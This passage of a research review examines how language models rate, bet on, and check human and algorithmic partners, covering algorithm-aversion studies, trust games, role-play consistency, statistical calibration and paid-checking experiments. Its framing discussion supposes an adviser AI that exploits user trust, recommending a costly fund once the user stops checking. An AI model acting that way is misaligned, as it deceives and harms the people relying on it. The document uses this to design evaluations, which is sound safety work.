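(In their text, Bo and colleagues assign the largest gap to the larger Llama 3 model, but their averages by model size are only correct if it belongs to the smaller one.)

Most of the tasks came from a 2019 survey by Castelo and colleagues, in which people trusted the human more than the algorithm in 77% of tasks. Five of the eight models gave answers that showed more trust in the human in all 27 tasks. Larger models had a smaller average gap between trust in the human and trust in the algorithm, but their gaps varied across tasks more like those in the human answers, making them a better guide to where people are most averse to algorithms.

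The wording favoured the human somewhat, since the prompt might compare "a pilot" with just "an algorithm". When Bo and colleagues wrote "expert algorithm" instead, the gap shrank but did not disappear. Calling the algorithm an "LLM agent" widened the gap. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language model outputs exhibit algorithm aversion?*, found that GPT-3.5 gave algorithmic tools lower trust ratings when the decision's objective was centred on people than when it was centred on machines. Human participants showed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and this study also measured ratings.

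In Bo and colleagues' second study, the models had to bet. Each prompt listed ten past predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm and the correct answers. It then told the model to bet $100 on one of them to get a further prediction right. One source had an accuracy of 90% and the other 50%, and the researchers varied which was which. (In their sample prompt the weaker source is right six times out of ten, so these may have been the rates from which they drew the predictions. Even then, the weaker source would match or beat the stronger one in only about 3% of prompts.)

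The algorithm was the stronger source half the time, so a model that always made the better bet would have chosen it 50% of the time. The models chose it 69.9% of the time when predicting student performance and 69.6% when predicting whether people would reoffend. Their preference for the algorithm was weakest when diagnosing heart disease, where they chose it 52.8% of the time and the cardiologist 34.6%, and expressed no preference in the remaining answers.

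The researchers' regression shows how much the record mattered. Converting its coefficients into probabilities for a typical task gives the following chances of betting on the algorithm:

| Models | Algorithm 50% accurate, human 90% | Algorithm 90% accurate, human 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, mid-2024 | 69% | 78% |
| Larger, mid-2024 | 32% | 97% |

The smaller models hardly responded to the track records of the algorithm and the human. They bet on the algorithm about two times in three even when it was no better than a coin toss and the human was nearly always right. The larger models usually bet on whichever had the better record, but they made more mistakes when that was the human. GPT-4 Turbo did not consistently favour the algorithm, and the smaller Llama 3.1 model bet roughly at random.

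The labels seem to have caused the bias. When Bo and colleagues called both sources algorithms and named them A and B, the models as a group showed no consistent preference.

Most of the models therefore rated humans as more trustworthy but bet on algorithms. On the tasks that appeared in both studies, the median model was 2.62 times as likely to favour the human in its ratings as in its bets. Six of the eight models switched which source they favoured. Claude 3 Sonnet leaned toward the algorithm both times, and the smaller Llama 3.1 model leaned toward the human both times.

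Bo and colleagues describe this as a gap between stated and revealed preferences, terms that economists use for what people say they want and what they choose. But the two studies differed in more than the type of answer:

| | No record shown | Record shown |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | First study | Not tested |
| Bet | Not tested | Second study |

In the first study, a model had little to go on except how people write about pilots and algorithms. In the second, it also had a record of twenty predictions. The reversal could come from that record, from the change from ratings to bets, or from both. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the different methods make direct comparison difficult, and point out that human studies of stated and revealed preferences also use different methods. Even so, the reversal is another reason not to treat a model's trust rating as a measure of its reliance.

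### The January 2026 rerun

In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both studies with six newer models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Llama 4. The large gaps in favour of humans disappeared. Only GPT-5's average gap differed significantly from zero, and it favoured the algorithm (p = .04).

All six models nevertheless rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance would predict. The average gap can be near zero despite this if the human is rated higher on fewer tasks but by a larger margin. For example, if a model rated the algorithm 5 points higher on 18 of 27 tasks and the human 10 points higher on the other nine, the average gap would be zero. The human still tended to receive the higher rating on the more subjective tasks.

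The bets became much more accurate. The same conversion of the new regression gives these chances of betting on the algorithm:

| Models | Algorithm 50% accurate, human 90% | Algorithm 90% accurate, human 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, January 2026 | 7% | 98% |
| Larger, January 2026 | 4% | Over 99% |

The models may still prefer algorithms somewhat, since they were slightly more accurate when the algorithm was the stronger source, but the evidence is borderline (p = .06). The difference between ratings and bets also reversed, with all six models now favouring the human less often in their ratings than in their bets. Bo and colleagues can't identify the cause, but they suggest that the models reason better and that their training data contain more favourable views of AI.

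A model that picks the better forecaster is a more useful assistant but may be a worse stand-in for a person. Bo and colleagues warn that newer, more mathematically capable models may be less appropriate for simulating people, who do have biases about algorithms. They add that it is now hard to know which models still have known human characteristics. Other comparisons with people, discussed later, also suggest that greater capability does not make a model more human-like. An evaluator who upgrades the model behind a simulated user may therefore unintentionally change that user's attitude to AI.

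The warning is reasonable, but the bets are weak evidence for it because no people took the same test. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw forecasts that missed by various amounts, and the model's advantage was harder to judge than nine right answers against five. Dietvorst and colleagues expected that people would keep betting on an algorithm after seeing it err if its advantage were large enough. People who saw Bo and colleagues' ten rows might also choose the better source nearly every time, which would make the newer models the more human-like ones.

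### The missing control group

Dietvorst and colleagues could attribute the loss of bets to seeing the model's forecasts because other participants had bet without seeing them. The quantity they were interested in was a difference:

effect of seeing the record = P(bet on algorithm | record shown) − P(bet on algorithm | record withheld)

Every prompt in Bo and colleagues' second study showed both records, so the study gives only the first term. It can show which source a model chooses for a given pair of records and whether the model responds to a better record, but not whether including the algorithm's errors in the prompt made the model less likely to bet on the algorithm. The ratings can't supply the missing term because they aren't bets.

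An earlier workshop study shows how much this matters. Bo, Mok and colleagues (2024), in *Does GPT Distrust Algorithms?*, kept all four of the original conditions and ran GPT-3.5 through 50 conversations in each. In the version closest to the first human study, GPT-3.5 forecast students' class rank and then chose between "Myself" and a statistical model for one final forecast. The combined shares and test statistics imply these results:

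| Forecasts seen before the bet | Bets on the statistical model |
|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-3.5's own | 49 of 50 |
| The statistical model's | 6 of 50 |
| Both | 33 of 50 |

(The text of the study gives 34% for the last row, which is probably the share of bets on "Myself".)

GPT-3.5 almost always bet on the statistical model when it had not seen the model's forecasts, but did so only 39% of the time when it had. By Dietvorst and colleagues' definition, this is strong algorithm aversion. When GPT-3.5 saw both sets of forecasts (last row), it bet on the statistical model 66% of the time. That is a large loss of trust compared with the control group, but it would look like a preference for algorithms in a study without one.

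The missing control may help explain why the Toronto researchers reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5 was averse to algorithms and in 2026 that it was appreciative of them. The two studies addressed different questions, and both findings could be correct. They also used different prompts and different human alternatives, which may also have contributed to the difference.

Even with the control group, GPT-3.5's fall in bets on the statistical model matches the human result only in direction. In the human studies, people who saw both the statistical model's mistakes and their own were among the least likely to bet on the model. GPT-3.5 gave up on the statistical model when shown only that model's mistakes, but bet on it far more often when also shown its own, which is a more sensible response than the human one.

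The word "Myself" is also a problem. Human participants choose between a person and a machine, but the prompt didn't tell GPT-3.5 to play a person, so it was arguably choosing between two machines. Results also varied widely with the task and the description of the human alternative. The researchers tested five tasks with four descriptions each and found results consistent with aversion in 12 of the 20 combinations. For heart disease, GPT-3.5 relied on the statistical model in at least 98% of cases when the alternative was itself, whether or not it had seen the model's forecasts. That fell to 24% when the alternative was an expert cardiologist and GPT-3.5 had seen the forecasts.

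Neither study used personas, so neither provides direct evidence about simulated users. Evaluators could get that evidence with little extra work by adding a persona and restoring the group that sees no record.

Even that experiment would end with one bet, so the model would never have to decide whether to go back to an adviser it had stopped using. The man with the savings adviser can stop following its advice after a mistake, watch it for a few weeks and then decide to try again.

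## Repeated trust games with GPT-4 agents and with people

Economists measure trust between strangers with the trust game. The first player starts with $10 and chooses how much of it, *N* dollars, to send to the second player. The experimenter triples this amount, so the second player receives 3*N* dollars and chooses how much to return. If the first player sends $6, the second receives $18. If the second player returns $9, the first ends up with $13 and the second with $9. If the second player returns nothing, the first is left with $4.

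Writing *r* for the share of the tripled money that comes back, the first player ends the game with

10 − *N* + 3*rN* = 10 + *N*(3*r* − 1)

Sending money therefore pays only if the second player returns more than a third. Economists use *N* as the measure of trust.

In the repeated version, the same two people play several rounds, and the first player gets a new $10 each time. If the partner keeps everything, the first player can send less in the next round and more again later. The repeated game could therefore show trust falling and recovering, unlike the single bet in the algorithm-aversion experiments.

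### What GPT-4 agents do in a single round

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, had language models play these games in character. GPT-4 wrote 53 personas, including a software engineer in New York and a chef in Miami, and the prompt told the model to forget that it was an AI and be one of these people. The model also had to state its beliefs, desires and intentions before naming an amount. Unlike the models in Bo and colleagues' experiments, these models played people, but not people who use an AI system.

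The researchers compared GPT-4 with published human results. Two of the comparisons test why players decide to trust. In one, the second player cannot return money, so anything the first player sends is a gift. In the other, the player chooses between a sure $5 and a 46% chance of $10, with the outcome decided either by another player's cooperation or by a plain gamble.

| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
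| Average sent when the partner can return money | $6.00 | $6.90 |
| Average sent when the partner cannot | $3.60 | $6.30 |
| Chose to trust a partner | 54% | 72% |
| Chose the gamble | 29% | 21% |

GPT-4 matches people in the direction of the effect both times, and Xie and colleagues conclude that it has "high behavioral alignment" with them. But the effects differ considerably in size. People sent $2.40 more when they could get something back, which is 40% of what they sent. GPT-4 sent only 60 cents more, or about 9%. It would have given away nearly all the money it sent in the trust game anyway, so the amount is a poor measure of its trust.

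### Several rounds with the same partner

For the repeated game, Xie and colleagues formed 16 pairs of personas for GPT-4 and another 16 for GPT-3.5, with the same model playing both sides. Their human standard came from the published figures of a 2004 experiment by Cochard and colleagues, also with 16 groups. They found three common patterns in the human results and counted how many of the models' groups showed each one:

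| Pattern | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The second player usually returns more than the first player sent | 14 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| The share returned stays stable, except in the last round | 14 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| The amounts do not fluctuate often | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

They counted a share as stable if it changed by no more than 10% from one round to the next. They don't give the same counts for the human groups, but they describe those groups' behaviour as complex, so GPT-4 may have been more regular than people are.

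In one typical game between two GPT-4 agents, the first player sent $7 in the third round and got $10.50 back, then sent $8 in the fourth and got $12 back. Its stated reason for sending more was that the other player had consistently returned half. This is some evidence that a model playing a person can respond to a good record, at least over a few rounds.

But two players with no memory, who therefore learn nothing, could also show all three patterns and pass this test. Suppose the first always sends $5 and the second always returns half of the $15 that arrives. The second player returns $7.50, which is more than the $5 sent, the share returned is always 50%, and the amounts never change.

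If the second player keeps everything in round four and goes back to returning half in round five, the share returned drops from 50% to zero and then rises again, so the pair fails the stability criterion whatever the first player does next. A first player who cut the next payment to $1 and took five rounds to get back to $5 might be behaving exactly as a person would, but the pair would still fail. The second player also decides what share to return, so the stability of that share is weak evidence about the first player's trust.

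Xie and colleagues did not script a betrayal, and their GPT-4 partners were mostly reliable, so their results can't show how far trust falls after a bad round or how long it takes to return. The prompts also omitted the number of rounds, so the models couldn't anticipate the last round, where the human pattern changed.

The partner differs from an adviser, too. A second player can disappoint only by keeping too much, and the first player sees this immediately, in dollars. The man with the savings adviser has to work out whether the advice was bad at all, and whether the cause was incompetence or a conflict of interest. He can also look up the charges before he buys the fund, whereas the first player has nothing to check before sending the money. (Experiments that measure trust by paid checking, which the next section covers, come closer to his situation.)

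Xie and colleagues did vary whether the partner was a human or a language model, but only in the single-round game. Most models sent more to the human. Vicuna-33b, an open model, sent 40 cents more than usual to a partner described as a real person and 84 cents less to one described as "a complicated LLM". This gap could reflect generosity rather than distrust of AI, because a language model has no obvious use for money. A player that sends money mainly out of generosity has a good reason to send a model less, whether or not the player expects to be cheated. Xie and colleagues also had no human data to compare with this result.

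### When stated beliefs and play come apart

Evaluators who want a suspicious simulated user usually describe one in the persona and assume the model will make the choices such a person would make. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested a version of this assumption by asking models how different kinds of people behave in the trust game and then having the same models play those people.

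The researchers used two sizes of Llama 3.1 and one of Gemma 2, all open models that are now several generations old. They created 50 personas with randomly assigned personality traits, ages, education levels, political views and so on. Each model first ranked the values of a trait by how trusting it predicted such people would be. For instance, it might rank people who are very open to experience first, then those who are moderately open, then the rest. The researchers then ranked the same groups by the average amount the model sent when playing as them.

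They compared the two rankings with a Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The median across nine traits ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the wording of the question. For openness, the correlation was always 1. For age, the larger Llama model's ranking was the reverse of the one from its play when the question didn't mention the game, but identical to it when the question asked for dollar amounts.

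These correlations are rough. US citizenship has only two values, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1, and 50 personas spread over four age groups leave about a dozen in each. The sizes of the effects are more informative. When Mannekote and colleagues asked for dollar amounts, the models greatly overestimated how much personality would matter. For openness, they ranked the levels correctly, but their estimate of the share of variation in payments it would explain was about 55 percentage points too high. Part of this gap may come from the question, which asked the models to imagine an experiment that controlled for other factors, while the personas varied in everything at once.

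The researchers also tried putting beliefs directly into the role-play prompt. Sometimes these were the model's own rankings, and sometimes the researchers had altered them. The table shows how closely the model's play followed the rankings:

| Rankings in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with the model's own) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
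| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Both Llama models became more consistent when they were given their own beliefs, but no model reliably followed beliefs that differed from its own. The larger Llama's scores for the altered rankings are about what we would expect if it had ignored the alterations. The slightly altered rankings had a correlation of 0.8 with its original beliefs, and its play had a correlation of 0.5 with those beliefs, so unchanged play would have a correlation of roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 with the altered rankings. The same rough calculation gives 0.1 for the heavily altered rankings.

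In the last experiment, each model forecast how much a persona would send in each of six rounds, then played those rounds, with a partner whose returns were capped at $1, $3 or $5. The forecasts were mostly less accurate for later rounds. One sample forecast with the $1 cap was to send nothing in round one, $3 in rounds two and three, and nothing in round four. The stated reasons included testing the partner's trustworthiness, although the model had already been told that the partner consistently returned $1. This on-and-off sending is not a recovery of trust, because the partner had done nothing to earn it.

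### Why a distrustful persona may still be trusting

Mannekote and colleagues didn't test a persona described as distrustful. Their closest test is the altered rankings, which are probably harder for a model to follow because they contain generalisations it would not have made itself, whereas it would presumably predict that distrustful people send less. But the openness result suggests that a model playing a distrustful person may reduce the amount it sends by much less than its own description of such a person would imply.

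Direct instructions also have limited effect. When Xie and colleagues added "you must not trust the other player" to the persona, most models sent less money, but text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, sent only $1.26 less on average. Some of the money still sent may have reflected generosity, which the instruction didn't forbid.

The rest of the persona can also work against the description. Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that models are less consistent when a persona's views don't fit its profile, such as a conservative who is open to immigration. A courteous retired teacher who suspects every financial adviser may be another such persona, so the model could write polite, wary messages and still buy the fund.

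A persona that starts with little trust may still not change its trust as a person would. "Distrustful" describes a level of trust but not whether the person forgives a mistake after two good sessions or twenty, so the model has to supply that detail. Evaluators can at least check how often the persona follows advice from an honest adviser before using the persona to test a dishonest one.

### From one match to a general claim

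Hullman and colleagues criticise the inference from trust games to human trust in general, which comes from Xie and colleagues' study. They call this kind of inference heuristic validation and set out two conditions under which a model could validly stand in for people on a new task.

First, the model's training data must not include the experiments. Otherwise its score on familiar tasks will overstate how well it predicts people on unfamiliar ones. The trust game dates from 1995 and has a large literature, so GPT-4's training data very likely included the game and its usual results. The data is much less likely to have included a nine-week study of a financial adviser that starts acting against its client's interests.

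The second condition, that the model's errors must not distort the quantity the researchers want to estimate, is harder to meet. A model can be right on average while getting an effect badly wrong. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of people follow an adviser's next recommendation after a good session and 50% do so after a visible error, while simulated users follow it 70% and 60% of the time. If the two cases are equally common, both averages are 65%, but the error lowers human reliance by 30 points and simulated reliance by only 10. In one demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, labels from a language model were 90% accurate, yet the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

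Xie and colleagues also relied on the models' stated reasoning, which often sounded sensible and matched the amounts sent. Hullman and colleagues caution against using such reasoning as evidence, because a model's explanation can leave out factors that systematically affect its answers. Even if a simulated user explains its distrust well, distrust may not have guided its choice.

### Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

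Their alternative is *statistical calibration*, which uses a sample of real people to correct for the model's errors. The researchers collect human answers, have the model predict the answers of those same people, and then have it predict the answers of a much larger group from the same population. One version of the method estimates an average as

corrected average = *H* − λ(*S* − *L*)

where *H* is the average of the human answers, *S* is the average of the simulated answers for the same people, and *L* is the simulated average for the larger group. The number λ sets how much weight the simulation gets.

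Suppose that 50% of 200 participants follow a bad recommendation, compared with 60% of their simulated counterparts and 63% of 10,000 other simulated users. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 50 − (60 − 63) = 53%. The simulator's rate is 10 points too high for the 200 participants, but this error cancels out in the calculation. The estimate is 3 points above the human figure because the simulated rates suggest that the participants were slightly less inclined to follow advice than the population they came from. If the simulated answers bear no relation to what individual people do, the best λ is close to zero, and the estimate stays close to the human figure of 50%.

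With enough data, this gives a valid estimate even when the simulator is biased, but so far it has only slightly reduced the number of human participants needed. In the largest example that Hullman and colleagues give, researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The result was as precise as a study with at most 11,275 human decisions, so the simulated decisions replaced at most 1,275 human ones. Jessica Hullman suggests in *Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post about the paper, that we should expect modest gains in psychology because human behaviour is too noisy for any model to predict very well.

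Trust exploitation poses a more basic problem for calibration, which needs human answers from the situation being simulated. Ethical limits rule out collecting those answers in the most harmful cases. Researchers could calibrate a simulator on a study with small stakes and an adviser that makes honest mistakes. But to apply the correction to a ruinous betrayal after months of good advice, they would have to assume that the simulator's errors are the same in both situations, and calibration was supposed to replace that kind of inference.

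### The case for exploratory use

Much of the work in designing a test doesn't require an estimate of human behaviour. Evaluators may want to know whether an adviser ever recommends the costly fund, whether it waits until the user has stopped checking, or whether it recommends the fund more often after eight good sessions than after two. A transcript in which the adviser recommends the fund shows that it can do so, even if no real person would have answered quite as the simulated user did. Evaluators can run hundreds of variations, then use the most revealing ones in a smaller and safer study with people.

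Hullman and colleagues accept this kind of exploratory use but have reservations about using simulations to search for effects in people. Many effects in social science are small, so a slight bias in the model can create a false effect or reverse a real one. In one set of simulated experiments they review, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. The drop in trust after a visible error is fairly large in many human studies, so a simulator has a good chance of getting its direction right. It is much less safe to use one to look for a difference between an apology and a denial, or between recovery in five sessions and in eight.

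Jessica Hullman's post also proposes using models to explore what is possible rather than predict what is probable. Evaluators could do this by simulating users who forgive everything, users who never forgive and users who forget last month's mistake, without claiming that any of them is typical. An adviser that exploits only the forgiving users would be worth investigating. If it exploits none of them, evaluators learn much less, because real people may lower their guard in ways the simulated users did not.

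## Paid checking: how models gain, lose and regain trust in a partner

A person who doubts an adviser can often check the advice, but checking takes time or money. In two experiments from 2026, language models answering as themselves could pay to check a partner's work, so researchers could measure trust by what the models left unchecked.

Ratings may not measure the same thing as paid checking, though they would have been easier to collect. *Building and Measuring Trust* (2025) compared several measures of trust between language models, from explicit to implicit, and found that they were either weakly correlated or strongly negatively correlated. A model could therefore rate a partner highly and still check all of its work.

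### A game in which each check costs a coin

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, had four agents, A to D, play a series of escape games. Each agent has an arithmetic puzzle, and the team needs all four answers for the escape password. An agent sees only its own puzzle. For the other puzzles, it sees a public record of who has endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself.

In each round, an agent can pass, pay a coin to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random, so checking for too long is also dangerous. Each agent starts with four coins and keeps what it has left if it escapes.

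A, B and C are copies of the model under test. D follows a script that makes it right or wrong in each game. D always holds the fourth puzzle, so the others check D by paying to see that puzzle. They are never told when D is wrong, and have to infer it from a volunteer's death or from a conflict in the public record after someone has checked the puzzle and reached a different answer.

Some models check much more than others, whatever their partners have done. Chen therefore ran each model in two versions. One carried a running summary of earlier games into the next, and the other reasoned normally within a game but remembered nothing afterwards, so every partner was a stranger. The measure of trust is the difference between them:

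change in checking = checks per game with memory − checks per game without memory

A negative number means the model checked less because of its experience with its partners. Chen counted only games in which D was right, so that a conflict over a wrong answer in the current game could not raise the number.

Fewer checks can count as trust because skipping a check saves a coin but may kill the agent if the partner is wrong. The puzzles change every game, so an agent can't be skipping the check because it already knows the answer. A model's natural caution doesn't explain the difference either, since both versions share it. If a model had simply learned that checking is expensive, it should check equally little whatever D's record, so Chen tested this by giving D different records.

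These are the average numbers of checks per game by the three copies together:

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only | Reduction when D is always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 41% |
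| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 8% |

With a reliable partner, four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed and was still checking almost six times a game. The result for GPT-5.4 mini is doubtful, because Chen describes its drop as statistically significant in the main text, but the appendix implies that it isn't.

### Trust in whom?

The totals in the table include checks on A, B and C as well as on D. Multiplying them by the share of checks aimed at D gives a rough count for D alone:

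| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.18 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.76 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly ever checked D, even when D was a stranger. All the models tend to start with the first two puzzles and reach the fourth only in later rounds. As a result, D accounts for only about 6% of the drop in checking for GPT-5.1 and 4% for Gemini, compared with 29% for Claude Opus and 23% for Claude Sonnet. So most of what Chen calls trust in a proven partner is the model checking its own copies less.

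Memory may also have helped the team coordinate. One Opus agent said that earlier games had established "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern" in which everyone escaped in a single round. A team that escapes in the first round has no later rounds in which to check anyone, so better coordination would lower the number of checks even if no agent's opinion of D had changed.

Comparing the last two columns is safer, because the models had memory in both conditions and only D's record differed. After one failure in the first game, Opus checked D about three times as often as when D was flawless, and GPT-5.1 about nine times as often. Gemini 3.1 Pro never checked a flawless D, but checked D in most games after the failure. Unlike these three models, Sonnet hardly responded to a single failure.

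### What a failure changes

D failed in game 1, before it had any record, and then got the next ten games right. Opus still reduced its total checking 78% as much as it did with a flawless partner. The figure was 68% for GPT-5.1 and 100% for Sonnet. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking D as much as it would a stranger.

Chen also measured which agents the models checked when they renewed their checking. GPT-5.1 aimed 47.5% of its checks at D after the failure, compared with 7.1% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 27.5% at D, compared with 3.0%. Opus and Sonnet aimed about the same share at D as they did without memory, so Chen describes them as re-checking the whole team, including agents that had never made a mistake. However, D's share of Opus's checks was twice as high as when D was flawless (24.6% compared with 12.3%), so by that comparison Opus did single D out.

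Another schedule is closer to the savings adviser example. D was right for three games, wrong in games 4 and 5, and then right for the remaining six. Opus averaged 2.51 checks a game under this schedule and Sonnet 2.87, compared with 1.33 and 2.20 when D was always right. Both still checked D much less than they would have checked a stranger. These averages combine the three games before the failures with the six after them, so they don't show how sharply checking rose.

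Recovery was slower than the original growth of trust. A flawless D earned its reduction in checking within a few games. After failures, checking declined gradually, and for most models it didn't reach the same low level by game 11. Chen compares this with the human tendency for failures to count for more than successes, but in the Beta model from earlier, recovery is slow even with equal weights. Suppose an agent starts with *a* = *b* = 1 and stops checking once its trust reaches 0.80. With a flawless partner, it stops after three successes:

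(1 + 3) / (2 + 3) = 0.80

If the partner fails in the first game, it takes seven successes:

(1 + 7) / (3 + 7) = 0.80

Chen doesn't report recovery rates that would show whether the models weight failures more heavily.

### Clustered and spread failures

Two of the schedules have the same number of failures in different places. D fails in games 1 and 2 in one, and in games 1 and 5 in the other. Chen gives full figures for the two Claude models:

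| | Failures in games 1 and 2 | Failures in games 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus: share of checks aimed at D | 0.527 | 0.368 |
| Sonnet: share of checks aimed at D | 0.573 | 0.237 |
| Opus: all checks per game | 2.23 | 2.27 |
| Sonnet: all checks per game | 2.13 | 2.11 |

Total checking was almost the same after adjacent and spread failures, but much more of it was aimed at D after the adjacent ones. After the spread failures, Sonnet's suspicion of D was about the same as after a single failure (0.247).

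Counting D's failures and successes isn't enough to explain this. By the start of game 6, D has failed twice and succeeded three times under either schedule, so an agent that only counts would trust D equally from then on. Its trust would differ between schedules only in the early games, when both adjacent failures have happened but only one of the spread failures has. With the same starting values as before, its average distrust (1 minus trust) over the nine games in which D was right is 0.42 for adjacent failures and 0.39 for spread ones. Sonnet's share was 2.4 times as large for adjacent failures as for spread ones. Chen's game-by-game charts also show the difference lasting into the later games, where an agent that only counts would show none. An agent that gave recent games more weight would get the direction of the difference wrong, distrusting D more under the spread schedule because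 that schedule has the more recent failure.

Chen suggests that the models base their trust on a compressed story about the partner. Two failures in a row fit the story that D is unreliable, while two isolated failures may each look like an accident. This is plausible because the agents' memory is a running summary, and the model could drop an isolated mistake when rewriting it. Giving the agents a complete log instead would test the idea.

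The number of errors the agents noticed may also have differed. The agents have to work out that D was wrong, and they were probably still checking a lot in game 2 after the failure in game 1. By game 5, three good games may have made them check less, so they would have been less likely to trace a failed password to D. Chen's data on who checked whom might show whether this happened, but the published averages can't.

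The pattern isn't fully consistent either. When the adjacent failures came mid-run, in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed only 0.274 of its checks at D, less than after the spread failures, partly because this average includes three games before D had failed. In games 9 to 11, Opus's share was still lower after the mid-run failures (0.39) than after the early ones (0.55), perhaps because D had made a good first impression. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead had higher shares after the mid-run failures (0.92 and 0.43) than after the early ones (0.82 and 0.21). Sonnet aimed a smaller share of its checks at D after three early failures (0.448) than after two (0.573).

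Some of this is probably noise, because Chen ran each failure schedule only ten times per model, and the condition with a flawless D only five times. The confidence intervals for the main reductions in checking exclude zero for the four more capable models, but Chen reports no interval for the difference between adjacent and spread failures.

Chen had no human players, so we don't know whether people would react in the same way to how the failures were arranged. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), drivers' trust ratings during two failures in a row differed sharply from their ratings just before and just after. But that comparison doesn't show whether the same failures would have mattered less further apart. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, is a better starting point for a human version of the game.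 They varied how long people worked with a fault-diagnosis aid before it failed, and whether the failure was the first or second.

### How much checking is enough?

Trusting agents generally did well in Chen's game. GPT-5.1 scored highest under every schedule, from 3.80 coins per agent when D was always right to 2.60 when D failed three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest under every schedule. Across the schedules with failures, 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered and 1% from a wrong password.

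These scores depend heavily on the rules. Chen charged for checks and punished delay, so a model that rarely checked by default could do well without learning to trust anyone. GPT-5.4 mini scored 3.44 with a flawless D, higher than Opus (3.39) and Sonnet (3.08), although both Claude models reduced their checking far more. Gemini 2.5 Flash's caution might have been sensible under other rules, such as a very large penalty for one wrong answer.

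The baseline without memory shows how much a model checks a partner it has no history with, but not how much it should check. Researchers need to know the best checking policy to tell whether a model that starts checking less is complacent or has learned that its partner is good.

### A benchmark with a computable best policy

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) introduces 324 scenarios in which that policy can be calculated exactly. Each scenario involves three decisions about imperfect partners, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner, help one improve or pay for a safe alternative. The prompt states how likely each partner is to succeed, how this might change and what everything costs.

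The researchers found the best policy by working backwards from the last decision. The expected cost of an action is

cost(action) = expected cost now + Σ P(feedback) × lowest expected cost afterwards

where the sum covers every kind of feedback the action could produce. The best action is the one with the lowest cost.

In one scenario, a model has to complete a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another of type X. It can delegate each job to a partner for free or pay for a backup that always succeeds. For each type of job, the partner is in one of two hidden states. It has a 70% chance of being in state G, where it succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise it is in state W, where it succeeds 30% of the time. If the partner succeeds at the first job, the probability that it is in state G for X jobs rises to

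(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.875

A software change then has a 40% chance of redrawing that state with even odds, which lowers the probability to 0.725. The partner should therefore succeed at the final X job 73.5% of the time. Failure would cost 12, so delegating has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, slightly less than the backup's fee of 3.50. If the partner had failed at the first job, delegating the final job would have an expected cost of 5.88, so the backup would be better.

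So a single failure at an X job should end the delegation of X jobs here, but a failure at the Y job should not affect it, because the two states are independent. Delegation can also be useful as a test. Delegating the first job lowers the expected total cost from 7.54 to 6.63, with 0.68 of the reduction coming from the first job itself and 0.23 from learning whether to use the backup for the last job.

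Chu and Huang tested seven models, none of which Chen had tested. In 74 of the scenarios, the first decision was whether to test one of two partners before work began. Testing was worthwhile in 42 of these and a waste of money in the other 32.

| Model | Best choice at all three stages (324 scenarios) | Bought a wasteful test (of 32) | Skipped a worthwhile test (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
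| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

(Answers that the software couldn't read counted as errors and ended the scenario, which lowered the overall scores of DeepSeek and Qwen in particular.)

GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every stage in 314 scenarios. In the 74 opening decisions, the other six models' combined errors were mostly purchases of tests they didn't need.

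### Paying 0.30 to save 0.046

One scenario concerns an archive team that can test a junior source for a fee of 0.30. If the team skips the test and makes the best choices afterwards, its expected cost is 10.0086. If it buys the test, the expected cost is 10.2624, including the fee. The test's benefit before the fee is therefore

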